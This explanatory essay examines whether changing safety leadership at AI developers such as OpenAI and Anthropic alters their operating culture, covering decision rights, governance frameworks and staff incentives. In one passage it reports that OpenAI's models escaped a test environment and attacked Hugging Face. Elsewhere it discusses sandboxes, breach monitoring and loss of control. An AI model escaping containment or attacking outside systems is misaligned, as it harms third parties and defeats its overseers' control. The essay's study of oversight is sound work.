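# Whether replacing safety leadership changes an AI developer's operating culture

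## What is a safety leader, and what is an operating culture?

Companies that build the largest AI models employ people to test those models for danger, build safeguards and advise on training and release. These people make up the company's safety function. A safety leader is anyone who runs all or a large part of it, whatever their title. Safety leaders come and go quite often, and companies also merge, rename and abolish their posts. It isn't obvious that any of this changes how the rest of the company works.

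In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems at OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT), told staff that he was leaving. Mia Glaese, already the company's head of alignment according to Gizmodo, took charge of the safety teams under a new title, vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, one level below Glaese. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reported the moves, citing Wired. An engineer who had been testing models for Heidecke now had two new leaders. Would that engineer run different tests, and would the engineer's warnings be more likely to delay a launch? Would the people who train the models, most of whom never worked for Heidecke, notice any change?

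### The work and the posts

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides much of the work by stages in a model's life. While researchers are building a model, they contain it in sandboxes, closed computing environments that should stop it reaching anything outside. Once the company's own staff start using the model, safety teams test its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its makers intend) and monitor its behaviour closely. After public release, they also have to guard against misuse by customers and against misbehaviour by the model at a much larger scale. When one of these safeguards fails, they turn to incident response.

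Safety leadership posts tend to divide by type of problem. Alignment research is the most scientific. Its leader looks for ways to make future models trustworthy, with no guarantee of finding them, and may have little to do with next month's launch. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, an OpenAI rival founded by former OpenAI staff. In September 2026, Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*.

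A head of product safeguards deals with models that people are already using. OpenAI once separated this job from alignment research on future models. *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that in December 2023 the Safety Systems team handled misuse of existing models and products, while the Superalignment team worked on safety standards for superintelligent models that did not exist yet. That separation did not last, and Heidecke's work included alignment, rule-based rewards (scoring a model's answers against written rules during training) and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Comparing holders of that title across those years therefore means comparing somewhat different jobs.

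Other leaders assess catastrophic risk, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems. At OpenAI, this was the head of preparedness. According to Fortune (2025), the company advertised the post in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, warned that it would be "a stressful job". The nearest post at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, this officer approves relevant decisions on development and deployment and monitors whether safety measures get enough resources. The officer also reviews major contracts and receives staff reports of possible breaches. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also Anthropic's chief science officer, so a senior research executive approves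 its models.

People in ethics and policy posts usually work furthest from the models. They deal with what a company owes its users and what it tells governments. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported the exit of OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year.

Press reports blur these distinctions. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI later in 2026, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* called him a safety lead, and Kommersant called him head of the safety department. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Robinson as saying that he led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with each major launch. That work, over 12 launches, gave him an excellent view of the company, but it was a different job from the one Heidecke left.

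OpenAI's safety arrangements changed again within weeks of Heidecke's exit. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and handed biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Its statement, which now appears above The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), described research leaders for cyber, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Jain's title no longer included "interim", though that may be a spokesperson's shorthand and not a promotion. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

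The newsletter vizierprime still named Kaplan as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in June 2026. The July version of the policy describes the office without naming anyone. The table lists the officeholders at the two companies going into December 2026, with the month of the report or statement that named each one.

| Developer | Post | Holder | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | July 2026 |
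| OpenAI | Head of safety (in July, interim head of safety systems) | Saachi Jain | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Work on self-improving AI (previously head of preparedness) | Dylan Scandinaro | August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Jared Kaplan | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Alignment science lead | Evan Hubinger | September 2026 |

### Operating culture

Operating culture means the shared habits and assumptions that show in how people work, especially when speed and safety conflict. The best-known framework for analysing culture comes from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT. His *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, first published in 1985, distinguishes three levels of culture by how easily an observer can see them.

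Artefacts are the visible surface of a culture. In an AI company they include the organisation chart, the written safety policy and the system cards, which are the reports on testing and safeguards released with each model. Schein warned that artefacts are easy to see but hard to interpret. A long system card might come from a company that takes testing seriously, or from one that has learned what outsiders like to read.

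Stated values are what members of the organisation say they believe in. For example, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the July changes, he said he wanted safety work integrated with the building of frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He may well mean it, but people can sincerely hold a value and still set it aside whenever a deadline gets close.

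Underlying assumptions are beliefs so settled that members no longer notice them. In Schein's account, a group acquires them when a way of working keeps solving problems until nobody thinks of doing things differently. Robinson's resignation letter in The Atlantic describes something like this at OpenAI. As Asianet Newsable summarises it, he saw a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints" that relied on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then improving the safeguards. OpenAI has openly defended iterative deployment for years, so in one sense it is a stated value. It becomes an assumption when staff can no longer imagine waiting for proof of safety before a launch. Robinson argued that the method guarantees periodic failures, and that more capable models could make those failures too severe to learn from.

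That is one man's account, written as he was leaving, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. The blogger thezvi, who rates Anthropic well above OpenAI on safety culture, had the impression of a milder form of the same confidence at Anthropic. Some staff there apparently expect to muddle through because they are better at operations than their competitors. These impressions come from conversations, so they are weak evidence too.

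Outsiders can rarely observe an organisation's assumptions directly, but they can sometimes see what it rewards, who can stop things, and what its people do all day.

Incentives are whatever the organisation rewards or penalises, including through pay, promotion, computing resources and standing. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to Superalignment was a promise about incentives, since researchers tend to go where computing power is available. By August 2026 Altman was telling staff to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business. Safety researchers might reasonably wonder whether their work counted as a side quest, as The Next Web did.

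Decision rights are the recognised power to approve, delay or stop a training run or release, or to overrule someone who has done so. Anthropic has written one such right into its policy. OpenAI exercised one in early August 2026, when it slowed its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. The company did not say who made that decision.

Practices are what staff do, as distinct from what the policy says. If a policy requires a test before release, staff practice determines whether the test finishes before managers set the launch date, and whether anyone who can change that date reads the result.

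A safety leader's formal power and a developer's operating culture can change independently. A new safety leader might gain the power to block a release while bonuses still go to the people who ship products. Or engineers might become more careful because an incident frightened them, even though nobody's formal power changed.

### Five different events

"Safety chief leaves" is one headline, but at least five things can happen underneath it.

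1. A like-for-like successor takes over the same post, with the same team and the same boss. Heidecke's succession to Lilian Weng as OpenAI's head of safety systems in 2024 looks like a case.
2. An interim successor holds the post while the company searches, as Jain did in July 2026. Colleagues know that the appointment may be short. If an interim leader changes little, that may reflect the leader's views or only the weakness of a temporary position.
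3. The company merges two posts. Glaese's new title covers research and safety together, so a disagreement that two executives might once have had in a meeting can now take place in one person's head.
4. The company abolishes a team. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026. The staff may stay and the work may carry on elsewhere, but no single group answers for it any more.
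5. The reporting line changes, so that the same people answer to a different chain of managers. Chen's case for putting safety under research is that safety staff then take part in decisions from the start and are more than a final checkpoint. Critics reply, in The Next Web's summary, that a team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

Only a like-for-like succession can isolate the effect of the person. In the other four cases the post or its surroundings changed too, so if staff later behave differently, nobody can say how much of that is due to the new leader. Even a like-for-like succession usually coincides with other changes. OpenAI, for example, dissolved Superalignment in the same year that Heidecke replaced Weng. In July 2026, an interim successor, a merged post and a new reporting line all arrived together, around the time that OpenAI's models escaped a test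 environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company was also preparing to list on the stock market, so any later change in behaviour could have several causes.

Rules can also change while the leader stays, so tracking only personnel changes can miss them. Anthropic issued five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, apparently with Kaplan as the responsible officer throughout. The first was a complete rewrite that dropped an earlier commitment to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did.

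### Two expectations

Some people expect a new safety leader to matter a good deal, because a head of safety chooses which dangers to test for, whom to hire and when to object, and because good researchers follow people they trust. Altman seems to have believed something like this in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that he called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" for the Preparedness job and planned to make changes across the company with him. Two earlier OpenAI safety teams also ended when they lost their leaders. Superalignment ended after its co-leads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, departed, and AGI Readiness ended when Miles Brundage resigned. The leaders may have been holding these teams together, but a company that already wanted to close a team would probably pick the same moment.

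Others expect structure and incentives to outlast whoever holds the post. A new head of safety inherits the launch calendar, the pay scheme, the boss and the competitors, and these push cautious and bold people towards much the same decisions. Structure can also help. Anthropic's policy assigns duties to an office and requires that at least one board member receive any staff complaint about the officer, which should give some protection against a poor appointment. Scandinaro's case is less encouraging, because he was offered a large salary and had the chief executive's public backing, yet about five months later he had what The Next Web calls a narrower brief. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded his team, but says several research leaders now share the work and report to Jain.

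If the person matters most, a successor in the same role should visibly change practice even when incentives and decision rights stay the same. If structure matters most, practice should stay much the same after a succession and shift when someone changes pay, resources or the power to stop a launch. A leader might also matter mainly by winning such structural changes, in which case a succession could have almost no visible effect for a year and a considerable one after that.

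## What power does a safety leader have over training and release?

A safety leader can have power because the company's rules grant it or because colleagues listen. OpenAI's written rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), grant little. The framework is the company's policy for judging and limiting severe risks from its models, where "severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Appendix B, which sets out who decides what, mentions the head of OpenAI's safety organisation only once, as a partner in overseeing the framework, and assigns that person no decision of their own.

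This is the framework's second version, from April 2025, and OpenAI does not appear to have replaced it. The company said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds to classify a new model. Practice may have loosened since then. Under the 2025 text, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every launch in scope, but in November OpenAI wrote that its judgements about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. That could just be imprecise wording, since the November post also covers stages of training that the older rules barely address.

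### From test results to a launch decision

Before releasing a model, OpenAI must first decide whether its framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model meant for outside release, major new agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders from several departments, decides. Scope is one of the few questions the group settles by itself.

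OpenAI's testers then run automated tests, called scalable evaluations, with warning scores set in advance. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In each area the framework defines two levels of danger, High and Critical. In biology, for example, a model is High if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a person. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might find a way around refusals. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.

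A new safety leader could change a great deal at this step by commissioning harder tests, hiring people who know how real attackers work, or spending longer trying to draw out abilities that the model does not show at first. Half-hearted testing produces a reassuring score, and OpenAI itself treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. But a new leader could not move the High threshold alone, and the Safety Advisory Group has to approve the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability might lead to a disaster.

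The report goes to the group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a study in a biology laboratory or an assessment by outside experts. The group uses the scores as evidence but makes its own judgement, so its membership matters. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate.

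The head of safety has no guaranteed seat on the group. When OpenAI published version 2, Johannes Heidecke was head of safety systems, but a company spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for about two months. A successor to Heidecke might chair the group, sit on it or have no place on it, and would not make that choice. Because terms are short, a member who objects too often could also lose the seat without being dismissed, though this is an inference from the rules and there is no public evidence that it has happened.

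If the model has reached the High level, OpenAI needs safeguards in place before release. In a Safeguards Report, staff list the ways severe harm could still occur and match each one to a safeguard. They also present evidence on how well the safeguards work, estimate the remaining risk and note the limits of their information. For each safeguard, they have to choose how to measure it and what score is good enough. A safety leader has real discretion here, because those choices largely determine how hard the report is to pass. Two leaders could follow the same framework and ask for very different evidence that a model resists jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round its refusals.

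The group again has three options. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose better ones. Under the framework, it should try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. It also considers what other companies have already released. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it announces the change, keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. A new safety leader could dispute whether those conditions hold, but could not remove this exception from the framework.

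The steps described so far produce only a recommendation. "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, decides whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. It also decides how much money and staff the framework gets. Leadership can reject the group's advice or act without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A safety leader can therefore object in writing to a launch they think is reckless, and leadership can still approve it.

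The framework's definition of leadership does not prevent Sam Altman from designating a safety leader to make the final decision, which would give that person the power to stop a release. He could equally designate the head of a product division. Neither choice would require a change to the published rules, so outsiders could not detect it by comparing versions of the framework.

The board oversees company leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair in September 2024, when Altman left it. The board's power is stronger than any the safety function has, but the framework doesn't require the board to approve a launch beforehand, and reversing a launch is harder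 than delaying one. The board also depends on others to keep it informed, and Appendix B includes no right for the head of safety to take a disagreement to the committee. The head of safety could presumably contact Kolter anyway, but would have to rely on personal standing to do so.

Two provisions give dissenters some help. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, though a launch that leadership approves against advice is not a breach. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. If leadership overruled the group, hundreds of colleagues could in principle find out, which probably makes leadership more reluctant to do so.

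### Training, and the case of Astra

A safety leader has even less formal power over training. For a model at the High level, OpenAI requires security controls during development, but most safeguards can wait until release. It requires full safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Under its rule for cyber capabilities, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

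OpenAI applied this rule to its Astra model in August 2026. Based on a few days of evaluations and on expert assessments, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

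By mid-August, some Astra training and evaluation was going ahead under the new requirements while many other workloads stayed paused, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That may well have been within the rules, since at that stage the company had only failed to rule out the Critical level and could say that its new controls were the ones the framework called for. Still, an unnamed person or group had to judge those controls good enough for work to continue. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before it had done so.

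Astra is evidence that weak written powers don't necessarily leave a safety function without influence. The company accepted delay and expense because of test results, even though its safety function could only make recommendations. But this happened weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and the same results might have had less effect in a summer without such an incident.

The August changes gave staff one direct power. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. They don't have to wait for the chief executive, but the power is narrow and shared among the teams.

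### A second framework, written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its threshold for harm is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to at least $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations during an election, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

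The new framework does not change the chain of decision-making. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework refers readers to Appendix B for details of who approves a deployment. It adds one overseer, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which supervises these risks for European purposes.

The head of safety systems and the head of preparedness may propose updates to OpenAI's framework, as may the Safety Advisory Group, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are needed. Material changes then go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish board for oversight, and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days.

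A new head of safety systems gets a written right to make suggestions, which is more than Appendix B offers, but lawyers decide what happens to them. By August, three months after publication, the head of preparedness had moved to other work, so one of the two safety posts on the list of proposers may have been vacant. The list does not name Mia Glaese's new post, although she may count as executive leadership.

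The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. Company leadership then decides, subject to the board, so the executive whom the framework is supposed to constrain can approve changes to it.

A developer's published governance framework may indirectly give its safety leader more influence over releases. California's act requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that don't. OpenAI has now written that it will not deploy a model with unacceptable remaining risks unless it adds measures that reduce them sufficiently, though the company still judges what is acceptable. A safety leader can therefore sometimes argue that a launch would break the law, not just that it is unwise, which gives the general counsel a reason to take the objection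 seriously.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, a safety officer does have decision-making power. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. According to Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They send their decisions, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

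Usually the board and the Trust only receive this information, but both must approve the report when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to dangers that other developers are creating anyway. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this as an additional commitment for special cases. How often it applies will depend on who judges whether the argument plays "a major role", and presumably the officer and the chief executive judge that first. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

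The policy's approval procedure also has no tie-break if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Read literally, the procedure requires both to approve, which would give the officer a veto. In practice, who can remove the officer might matter more, and Anthropic does not specify in the policy's governance rules who appoints the officer. The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy together, but the board must approve those changes after consulting the Trust. That is a firmer check than OpenAI's, where leadership can approve changes to the Preparedness Framework unless the board intervenes.

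Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies on committees. Under version 2 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, a model that reaches an early-warning threshold triggers a response plan. Corporate governance bodies, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, review and approve that plan. Before general release of a model with a dangerous capability, the appropriate body must also find its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Google has since revised the framework, so the names of the bodies may have changed.

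| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 rules) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | The board |
| Anthropic (July 2026 rules) | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody named for ordinary cases; the board and the Trust receive the decisions |
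| Google DeepMind (February 2025 rules) | Staff who prepare the response plan or safety case | Corporate governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council | Nobody named |

These rules imply different effects when a safety leader is replaced. A new Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic can refuse approval from the first day, even if few people trust them, whereas a new head of safety at OpenAI inherits a team and the right to make recommendations. Where a committee decides, any one departure should matter less, provided the other members understand the evidence.

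### Influence without authority

Safety leaders have other ways to affect a launch. In *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven distinguished power that comes from holding a recognised position from power that comes from expertise or from being admired. A successor receives the first kind with the job but mostly has to earn the others.

Early access to plans is probably the most useful form of informal power. If a research director tells a head of safety in March about plans for an agent that will handle customers' email, they can agree on a design that limits what the agent can send. A head of safety with the same job description who learns about the agent in June, when the Capabilities Report arrives and marketing has already booked the launch, can only propose delay, which is expensive and makes enemies. Mark Chen promised this kind of access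 when he said safety staff would have an earlier role in decisions. Unless OpenAI writes it into a rule, it depends on research managers continuing to invite safety staff.

Recruitment builds a safety leader's influence more slowly, but that influence can last longer. A leader whom researchers respect can hire people who would otherwise go elsewhere, and those people choose the tests and write the reports. Personal trust matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. If a test result falls just under a threshold, a chief executive may agree to a three-week delay when the request comes from someone whose earlier warnings turned out to be right, but refuse the same request from a newcomer.

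Few researchers have directly studied safety leaders at the largest AI developers. The closest evidence comes from interviews with technology workers whose job is to make products more ethical or fair. These workers usually have to win the cooperation of colleagues they can't give orders to.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people in Silicon Valley companies whom they called "ethics owners". In corporate language, owning a project means being responsible for it across several departments, usually without controlling them. Ethics owners had to turn outside criticism of the industry into procedures that engineers would accept, in companies that believed in solving problems with technology, trusted talented people to know best and deferred to the market. *Owning Ethics* warns that ethics work could end up reproducing those beliefs, for instance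 by treating an ethical problem as one more thing to fix with a tool. A person who persuades engineers in their own terms may succeed on many small questions but find it increasingly hard to ask whether the company should build the product at all.

A wider sample points to the same dependence on individuals. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents about how responsible AI work was organised and what would make it effective. Much of the work was reactive, starting after bad publicity or outside pressure. Responsibility for it was often unclear, and companies' performance measures captured it poorly. In many organisations, it depended on motivated people going beyond their formal roles. When one of them leaves, there may be no formal vacancy for the extra work they did.

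For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. They found "decoupling", a gap between companies' formal policies and the work their people actually did. These workers struggled to get attention in organisations focused on product launches, and they could rarely express their results in the metrics that companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisation did separate damage by cutting them off from knowledge and relationships they needed. A worker who had spent months gaining a product manager's trust might have to start again with someone new when that manager moved. Raising a concern was therefore personally risky, and workers from marginalised backgrounds felt this most.

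Seniority and technical skill give people only limited power to resolve ethical concerns. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about their own ethical concerns. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve the problems they had identified, because of the organisation's incentives or because they could not afford to risk their jobs.

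All four studies rely on people's accounts of their own work, and people who feel thwarted may be more willing to talk. None compared an organisation before and after a leader left. The interviewees also mostly worked on issues such as fairness, and many were fairly junior. OpenAI's head of safety is in a far stronger position than they were, managing large technical teams, producing reports that the launch process requires and probably able to get a meeting with the chief executive. But the head of safety still has to persuade somebody else to delay a launch, so the findings seem likely to apply, though less strongly.

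If a safety leader's influence depends on working relationships, a departure at OpenAI could weaken it considerably without any change to the Preparedness Framework. The successor would receive the same reports and send them to the same group, but might not get an early phone call about a risky project, or the benefit of the doubt when a result is ambiguous. Some of this loss is avoidable, because an insider such as Glaese, who already ran alignment, starts with relationships that an outside recruit has to build, and experienced deputies can maintain others. However, the July 2026 changes moved several safety leaders and reporting lines within a few weeks, so even people who kept their jobs may have had to work out again whom to call and whether that person would listen.

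## Which incentives stay in place when the safety leader changes?

When a head of safety leaves an AI developer, an engineer on the training team may lose an ally. But the engineer still holds the same shares, reports to the same manager and has the same launch to prepare. Most of that engineer's rewards come from people outside the safety team.

| Reward | Who mainly controls it | What a safety leader can alter |
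|---|---|---|
| Equity | The board and chief executive, and investors through the share price | Perhaps the grants to safety staff, within a company budget |
| Promotion | Managers, under company-wide rules | Promotions within the safety teams |
| Launch dates | The chief executive and the heads of research and product | Can argue for a delay |
| Computing power | The chief executive and research leaders | How safety teams divide their share |
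| Standing among researchers | Other researchers, inside and outside the company | Whom to hire, praise and put forward |

AI developers publish little about how they promote people. In most large technology companies, managers propose promotions and compare candidates across teams, so a head of safety can probably promote safety staff but has little say over a product engineer's promotion. If that engineer's manager bases promotions on product launches, a new head of safety has to persuade the manager, or the manager's boss, to use other criteria.

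Computing power matters to researchers almost as much as pay, because they can't run experiments without it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an October 2025 podcast interview that senior executives split computing power between research and products, and that research leaders then divided research's share. A safety leader can only distribute what safety is given, and even a public promise like the 20% for Superalignment depends on the leader's superiors to honour it.

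Standing is probably the easiest of the five incentives for a safety leader to influence. Researchers want the respect of people they admire, so a leader with a strong scientific reputation can make testing look like serious work instead of paperwork, but much of that respect can go with the leader when they leave for another employer.

### Shares, listings and rivals

Employees at the largest developers earn more from equity than from salary. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to Wall Street Journal figures in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That is nearly three times the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, though a few highly paid researchers probably raise the average considerably.

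Safety leaders don't set the awards that AI developers use to retain staff. In August 2025, Sam Altman announced a one-off award for OpenAI's researchers and engineers, including those in safety, citing "movement in the market" for talent (Gülen, 2025). Meta had been hiring away OpenAI's researchers with very large offers. Safety researchers received the award because other companies wanted to hire people like them, so they would presumably have received it under any head of safety.

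Equity also makes leaving expensive. Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Only about half of that had vested, meaning the holders had earned the right to use those options. Staff normally have to stay to collect the rest.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its market value passed $2 trillion that day, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Under the staged rules that IBTimes UK describes, eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day and a further 35% once Anthropic publishes its 2026 results.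 Many of them therefore stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the share price over the next few months.

Equity gives staff reasons to want care as well as speed. One engineer can barely move a trillion-dollar company's share price, but a serious accident could wreck it. However, if an accident killed thousands of people, shareholders would lose at most the value of their shares, and the victims would bear the rest of the harm. Equity therefore gives staff too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes, which are the focus of preparedness work.

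Anthropic has tried to limit what investors can demand. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outside investors therefore can't vote in a board that would release models faster. They can still sell their shares, which would reduce the value of staff's own holdings. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*.

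OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June 2026. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company said then it might wait, because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". By December it was preparing to list in 2027, and on 3 December Brockman told staff that its most important measure was now "time-discounted revenue", which presumably means that revenue counts for less the later it arrives. *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that Brockman asked staff to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. OpenAI's annual revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target.

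Safety work looks bad on that measure. A three-week delay for testing postpones expected revenue. An accident that testing prevents would have cost revenue too, but the avoided loss doesn't appear in any month's figures. Alignment research on future models may have nothing to show for years. Brockman did make exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development, and managers may well treat safety as another, but the memo is too recent to tell. Whoever runs safety at OpenAI in 2027 will still have to work with the measure Brockman chose.

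Competition pushes in the same direction, and even a chief executive cannot remove it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development and said they would put safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) interprets the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. The company also argues in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own development. A new Responsible Scaling Officer with excellent judgement could still face that argument at every Risk Report.

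The market for talent sometimes rewards caution. When OpenAI paused some work on its models in August 2026, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more of its researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin says pressure on these companies works partly because they fear their own staff will decide they are "the bad guys". A respected safety leader has some influence over this incentive, because others may follow if the leader resigns in public, but the leader can use this influence fully only once.

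### A model of speed and care

A standard economic model covers jobs in which the employer can measure one part of the work much better than another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with teachers whose pay depends on test scores. They may work harder but neglect whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity or clear writing. Factory workers on piece rates may likewise produce more goods while neglecting their machines. Pay therefore affects what people work on as well as how hard they work. If an employer can't measure an important task, it may do best to pay a fixed wage and not reward the measurable task.

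Speed is much easier to see at an AI developer than care. A model either ships on the planned date or doesn't, but a tester who spent three weeks looking for problems and found none can look the same as one who spent an afternoon.

A small version of the model has two kinds of effort, speed (s) and care (c). The company rewards each unit of speed at rate p and each unit of care at rate q, where "reward" includes promotion and standing as well as money. Effort costs staff (s² + c²)/2 + g·s·c in time and strain. The number g measures how much the two get in each other's way. When g is positive, an engineer who is already rushing finds each extra hour of care more costly. Staff choose s and c to make their reward minus their cost as large as possible:

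p·s + q·c − (s² + c²)/2 − g·s·c

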